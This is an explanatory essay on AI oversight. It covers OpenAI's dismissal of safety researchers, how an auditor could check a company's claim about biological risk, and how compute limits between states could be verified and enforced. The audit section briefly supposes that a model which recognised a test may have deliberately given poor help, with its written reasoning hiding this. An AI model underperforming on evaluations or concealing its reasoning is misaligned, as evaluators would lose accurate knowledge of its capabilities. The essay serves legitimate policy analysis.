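In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an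 accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives their accounts.

OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had set out in an open letter. They said that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to discuss details because employment matters are private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the statement at length.

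The two accounts cannot both be complete, and outsiders cannot choose between them because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The company has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, and some disclosures to an outside organisation would justify dismissal. But an employee who does not know what the three did wrong cannot know what is safe to tell an evaluator, so the sensible course is to say less, even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. California's law protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, but METR is a private nonprofit, so talking to it is not reporting to the authorities.

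The November agreements do little to reassure such an employee. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects the company from rumours, and Apollo can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But under these rules, employees cannot use Apollo's team as a confidential channel. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would come much closer to providing one.

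### Checking a claim about biological risk

Suppose a company announces that its new model falls below its threshold for biological risk, which it defines as meaningful help to novices in making a known pathogen. It therefore plans to release the model without the stricter safeguards its framework requires above the threshold. An auditor would need several kinds of evidence to confirm the claim.

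Documents:

- the framework in force on the day of the decision, with earlier versions, to see whether the company had moved the threshold
- a dated test plan, to show that the company chose the pass mark before it saw the results
- all the results, including those of tests that the company repeated or abandoned
- training records that identify each version of the model, to confirm that the company tested the one it is releasing
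- the internal review and the record of the final decision, including any objections

Tests:

- a repeat of some of the company's own tests, on the exact version for release
- tests by biologists of a version without safeguards, similar to the ones OpenAI gave the British institute
- a trial with volunteers, on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task
- a search of the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test or held back

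Private interviews:

- the staff who designed and ran the tests, about what they would have tried with more time
- anyone who disagreed with the conclusion
- the executives who made the decision, about what result would have changed their minds

The volunteer trial would probably be the most persuasive of these, but it takes many people. If 14 of 100 volunteers complete the task with the model and 10 of another 100 complete it with only the internet, the model appears to add four percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 5 points to plus 13. If the company had set its threshold at a gain of 10 points, the trial could not show that the model was below it. With 900 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 1 to 7 points, which would support the company's claim to be below the threshold. But a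 trial of 1,800 people takes time, and Anthropic has already complained that stronger models appear before the results of laboratory trials come in.

Some doubts would remain even after a large trial. The stand-in task may be easier or harder than making a real pathogen. Users may discover better ways to prompt the model after release, or combine it with other tools. A model that recognised the test may have deliberately given poor help, and its written reasoning may not reveal this. The auditor could also confirm that the model is below the company's threshold without judging whether the threshold is low enough.

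The public might not see much of this evidence, because a detailed account of where a model fails at biology could help someone improve it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is now doing the closest thing to this audit, a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, so it needs the company's approval to publish its findings. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

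## How could an agreement between states be verified and enforced?

A company that breaks its own safety framework can be taken to court in California, but a state that breaks an agreement with another state seldom faces a court and can refuse to admit auditors. An agreement to limit the most powerful AI models would therefore need its own system of checks, and its members would have to punish breaches themselves. Inspectors could start counting AI chips almost immediately, but finding out what the chips are doing without exposing secrets would take years of engineering. Punishing a country as strong as the United States or China would be harder still.

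### Why rivals would have to check each other

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model above a certain size until they have settled how to test it. Each would rather both kept the agreement than both raced ahead. But each would gain most by cheating while the other complied, and lose most by complying while the other cheated. If neither can see what the other is doing, both have good reason to cheat or to stay out of the agreement.

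*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares the problem facing states to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people betray each other although both would gain from cooperating. It argues that verification can make possible an agreement that states would not otherwise reach. Towards the end of the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles gave American and Soviet negotiators more options, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

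Countries that hold back alone face the same problem as companies that do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a country that secures AI systems useful to terrorists still faces attacks if other countries leave theirs unsecured, and has also weakened its own industry.

### Why the checks would centre on chips

Training a model takes algorithms, data and computing power. Anyone can copy algorithms and data onto a drive, but computing power comes from physical chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and give off heat. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, because that is roughly what a leading model needs. This limit would exclude universities, small companies and people with gaming computers.

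Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record nearly every new chip and track it to the data centre that installs it.

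Inspectors can't tell whether a model is dangerous by counting chips, but if they know which models ran on the chips, they can test those models against whatever rule the states have agreed on, including a rule to stop developing a model whose risks nobody can manage. Governments could then check compliance with the promise to halt that companies made at Seoul.

Baker and colleagues break the job into four claims that a state would have to prove:

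1. Every large training run or deployment that it declared happened as described.
2. The models involved meet the agreed rules.
3. Its known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. It has no hidden data centres, and no scattered collections of chips large enough to break the rules.

A state that wanted to cheat would target whichever of these four is easiest to fake, so a system that checks three perfectly and neglects the fourth gives little protection.

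### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues set out six approaches, which they call layers. Three use technology and three rely on people.

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of the work it does | Someone has to trust the chips' suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with what the state declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
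| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted computers repeat a sample of it | The repeats need separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report breaches safely, and have a reason to | A small and loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People can lie without being caught |
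| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Using several approaches at once makes a breach harder to hide. If each of the six had an even chance of catching a particular breach, and the chances were independent, a cheat would escape them all about once in 64 attempts. In practice the chances are not independent, because the same circumstances can defeat several approaches. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if only a few committed people know about the project, and a secret data centre with no inspectors in it has no taps or sensors either.

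The approaches that rely on people are the closest to ready because they need no new technology. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports that the American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter a great deal to a Chinese engineer and perhaps to an American one. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical approaches until researchers solve many problems, such as how to tell from network traffic alone that a group of chips ran only the declared program.

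### What could work now and what would take years

According to Harack and colleagues, states could already verify a joint project in which they pooled chips and money. They could not yet verify rules about what computers in data centres are doing, but the researchers think they could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI weapons would remain hard to verify even then.

Harack and colleagues assume severe difficulties in their forecast, including that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that inspections will cover military and intelligence agencies. The forecast also depends on governments paying for the work.

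Devices attached to chips seem more promising than new features inside them. Redesigned chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's stock, and inspectors cannot check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Attached devices can use older, simpler technology that both sides can examine, and a focused effort might produce and install them in months.

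To protect secrets, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. It would work roughly like this:

1. While a developer trains a model, a device calculates a short string of characters from the code, the data and the finished model. Nobody can reconstruct the files from the string, but changing a file would change the string.
2. The developer hands the string to the inspectors and keeps the files.
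3. Later, the developer loads the encrypted files into the neutral data centre, which recalculates the string. If the two match, these are the files that the developer really used.
4. The data centre runs the agreed tests and releases only the result, such as whether the training stayed below the limit.

In 2025, Harack and colleagues were still calling for a roadmap for building such a data centre, so this part of the plan is the furthest from being ready to use.

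Human inspections could start much sooner than most other methods of verification, because inspectors need only permission to enter a data centre to count its chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe international teams that would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. In its *Summary* of their work, MIRI, the Californian institute where both work, compares this to the START treaties, under which Americans and Russians inspected each other's nuclear forces, and judges that inspections could begin almost immediately. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone, so Scher and Thiergart have every reason to want verification to work, but they still say that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research.

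### A worked example

Take a limit of 10^26 operations on the training of any one model, the figure that California's law uses. A chip such as NVIDIA's H100 can carry out about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but during training it spends much of its time waiting for data. Assume it sustains 4 × 10^14. Then the limit corresponds to

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

which is about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the limit, and one with 100,000 chips about 29.

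Inspectors could rule out a forbidden run with a method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. For example, a data centre with 20,000 of these chips could supply 3.6 million chip-days in the 180 days between two inspections, more than a forbidden run needs. If the operator says that the chips mostly answered customers' questions, the inspector does not have to confirm all of that work. If the logs, the power readings and a repeated sample of the work together account for more than 700,000 chip-days, fewer than 2.9 million are left, which is too few for a forbidden run to have taken place at this site since the last visit.

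A careful inspector would allow for a cheating operator getting more computation out of each chip. At 6 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a forbidden run takes only 1.9 million chip-days, so the operator would have to account for 1.7 million chip-days. The inspector would also carry unexplained chip-days forward from one visit to the next, since a run can start before a visit and finish after it.

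The obvious way to cheat is to split a training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one large model together. Twenty such sites would reach the limit in about 29 days if splitting the work did not slow training, and each would use only 145,000 chip-days, or 5% of the limit. An inspector who judged each site alone would find all twenty under the limit. The accounts therefore have to cover every chip a developer controls, including rented ones.

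Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer users mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to read any code, and existing technology would need only minor changes.

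A developer could also split a run on paper by stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations, renaming the model and continuing to train it. The rule would have to count every operation that went into a model, including the training of any earlier version it started from.

### Better algorithms wear the limit away

The most serious objection to any limit on computing power is that algorithms keep improving, which also weakens California's fixed threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

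| Chips | Time needed now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,900 days | 480 days | 80 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days | Under a day |

If the limit stays at 10^26, developers can legally train much more capable models every year. If the states lower it to keep up, inspection gets harder. At the site with 20,000 chips, a sixfold lower limit would allow only 480,000 unexplained chip-days. The operator would have to account for 87% of the chips' time, up from 19%, and 98% after another sixfold cut a year later. Baker and colleagues note that it is hard to tell small violations from statistical noise with methods based on sampling and approximation.

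It is uncertain exactly how fast the cost of reaching a given AI capability is falling. An older projection by CNAS, a Washington think tank, has it falling about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, through better algorithms and cheaper hardware together. After one year, that rate would still cut the time needed on 10,000 chips from 290 days to about 72.

The limit in the example may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases considerably fewer (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had pushed the frontier forward and that much of the recent progress had come from algorithms, according to the Chinese news report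 *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家). McCandlish said that Anthropic had been recommending a regulatory threshold of 10^25 since June. In the example, 10,000 chips would reach that threshold in 29 days.

On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements based on computing power. Another user replied that the statement covers most of the models and that the largest may well have used more. Both are right, but the problem remains because an agreement has to cover the second-largest models too if they are dangerous.

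Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommending that regulators use them to decide which models need closer examination, update them as the technology changes and combine them with other measures. This is convincing for a national regulator, who can test any model that looks worrying, but less useful to a state that cannot get into its rival's laboratories. Lowering the threshold would also increase the number of models to examine, and Epoch AI points out that even a fixed threshold catches more models every year.

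States could also restrict the research itself. Scher considers 28 ways to verify a ban, including full-time auditors, AI systems that review code and report only breaches, and registers of planned experiments. But about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight high-end chips to develop, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. He replies that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger, more visible clusters to find out which ones work at scale. He also guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

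States could also limit a measure more closely tied to what models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Kaplan replied that those later stages can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on an index of general capability where o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan prefers a mixture of capability tests, embedded auditors and a delay before companies use new models internally.

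These measures track a model's danger more closely than a count of operations does, but applying them requires access to the model, whereas an inspector can count chips without seeing any code. States that distrust each other would probably have to start by counting chips, accept that a compute limit becomes less useful every month, and replace it as soon as they can agree on access to the models.

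### Inspections could expose secrets

A company's training methods and model weights are worth billions, and some data centres also serve armies and intelligence agencies. An inspector from a rival country might steal something or plant a device.

This worry already limits much friendlier inspections. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its November review, even though Anthropic had invited METR in and the two are on good terms. A Chinese inspector in California, or an American one in Hangzhou, could expect to see far less.

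How much an inspection reveals depends on the method. Counting chips shows how much computing power a country has, which its rival has probably already estimated from satellite pictures and sales records. Power meters reveal a little about what kind of work the chips are doing. Network taps could reveal nearly everything, so both sides would have to examine the taps before installing them and make sure the only information to leave the site was whether the country was complying. Harack and colleagues also advise governments not to put AI data centres next to sensitive military equipment, which adds no expense if they decide early enough.

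A system that can watch every large computer in a country could also help the government control its own people or companies. Baker and colleagues would limit this danger by restricting the checks to very large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any action that shuts chips down.

### Hidden sites

Finding chips that inspectors do not know about is the hardest problem, and it gets harder as limits fall. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips is still mostly detectable, because it draws about 10 megawatts and its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. Their main evidence is an experiment by Joshua Clymer, whose program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of cooling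 units as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

In the worked example, a hidden site with 10,000 chips needs 290 days to break the limit, but a year later it needs only 48. Other draft agreements set stricter limits. The lowest cap Koopmanschap and Barten list is 10^24 operations for a model's total training, which a site with 1,000 chips would exceed in 29 days. Satellites would probably miss a site that small.

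These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 100,000 chips, though it would draw about 100 megawatts and be difficult to disguise.

Tracking chips works better than searching for buildings. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the others are traceable too, which would leave about a million with no known owner. In principle, a million chips could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. They would need roughly a gigawatt of power, so they would be hard to hide in one place, but a small fraction of them could perform the same number of operations more slowly.

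Inspectors would also need to look beyond the leading AI developers, which by Epoch AI's estimate together probably hold less than half of the world's AI computing power. Cloud companies, governments and other businesses hold the rest, and a cheat could rent computing power from any of them.

The unknown stock of existing chips would matter less over time if every new chip were registered as it left the factory. A hidden stockpile could not grow, and its chips would fall further behind with each new generation. China's own chip factories would have to join the register, or a growing number of chips would go unrecorded.

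### What would follow a breach

Detecting a breach is separate from punishing it. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave punishment out of their study, and Koopmanschap and Barten also cover only detection. Nuclear safeguards separate the two as well. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects, and when a state appears to have broken the rules, it refers the case to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

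North Korea's case shows the strength and weakness of having the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report breaches to the UN Security Council. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the IAEA inspect two sites. The agency's board declared it in breach and reported it to the Council without having to prove what the sites contained. An AI agreement could copy this rule by treating a refusal to let inspectors into a data centre as a breach in itself. But in North Korea's case, the Council only urged the country to reconsider. After years of bargaining, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions a few days later.

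Even that would be impossible against the United States or China, because each can veto the Council's decisions. The other parties would have to act on their own, and they have three main options.

A group of countries could enforce an agreement by closing their markets to all of an offender's AI services. The European Union can already restrict a model under its AI Act. Closing markets would hurt companies with customers abroad but do little to a secret government project that sells nothing, and downloadable models are very difficult to block. Wider trade penalties would hurt more. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the United States should be ready to threaten trade "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. But China can retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes a truce in which Beijing kept rare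 earths flowing in return for lower tariffs, and quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who notes that American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

Cutting off chips fits the offence, since the offender loses the means to repeat it. But the offender would keep the chips it already has, and Washington has already used much of this threat against China. The most advanced NVIDIA chip that Chinese buyers can license is the H200, and they are ordering few, the American Treasury secretary said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November, including for foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Beijing would not fear losing access to chips it already does without. Offering access as a reward might work better. Baker and colleagues suggest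 that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it could replace blanket bans with narrower rules and let its companies sell more.

One way to enforce an agreement is to match a breach, so that if one side exceeds the limit, the other stops observing it too. This needs no institution, and nobody can veto it. The response can also be partial. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, the United States withheld its own data and notifications, while both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads. The United States withdrew completely from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, which Russia denied. Matching only deters a state that prefers mutual restraint to a race, and if it fails, the race resumes.

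Of the three penalties, matching a violation is the most credible between equally powerful states, because the injured state would want to do it anyway. Restricting access to markets or chips works better against smaller countries, which lose more from being shut out.

Inspectors also have to detect a violation in time for other states to respond. The IAEA bases the timing of its checks on how quickly a country could turn material into a weapon, and aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month. An AI agreement would need the same kind of calculation. With 100,000 chips, a forbidden training run takes about 29 days now. On the sixfold estimate, training an equally capable model would take about five days a year from now. Quarterly inspections could come weeks after the run had finished, when the violator would already have the model and trade sanctions could not undo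 the training.

Some engineers would build the penalty into the hardware, so that a chip stops working unless it regularly receives a valid licence. The same device would both verify and enforce the rule. No country is likely to let a rival shut down its data centres, so the proposal depends on requiring several parties to agree before anyone can disable the chips.

### Which states would have to agree

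An agreement would need the United States and China, since nearly all the leading developers are in one or the other. The next most important participants are Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which control the supply of chips. Taiwan's participation would be difficult because Beijing regards it as Chinese territory and objects when it joins international agreements as a state. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could perhaps take part through a contract with the inspectors instead. Countries that rent out large numbers of chips, including several in South-East Asia, would also have to open their data centres to inspectors.

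In November, President Trump again opposed worldwide control of AI, as he had at the United Nations, and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The administration calls AI "SI", for super intelligence. His position seems to rule out a worldwide regulator, and probably the global framework that the UN Secretary-General wants within a year. It does not clearly rule out an agreement between two countries to inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did for decades without an international agency.

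The Chinese position sounds more welcoming but is no more detailed. Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China has not proposed limits on training or offered to admit inspectors in these exchanges.

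The vague language reflects a basic conflict of interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes coordination with authoritarian governments the last of three steps in his plan, "to the extent this is possible", and also wants democracies to keep as large a lead as they can. Goldstein and Salib think China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Beijing would prefer an equal limit on both countries, while Washington would prefer one that preserved the American lead. Better inspection would not resolve this conflict, although it would let each side see what it was giving up.

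The US and Chinese governments have taken some small steps. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular "super intelligence" dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to the American Treasury secretary. VOA found that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or decided which operations count as major. The two presidents have begun with one of the hardest promises to verify, because even counting every chip in both countries would not show whether a human had approved a missile strike.
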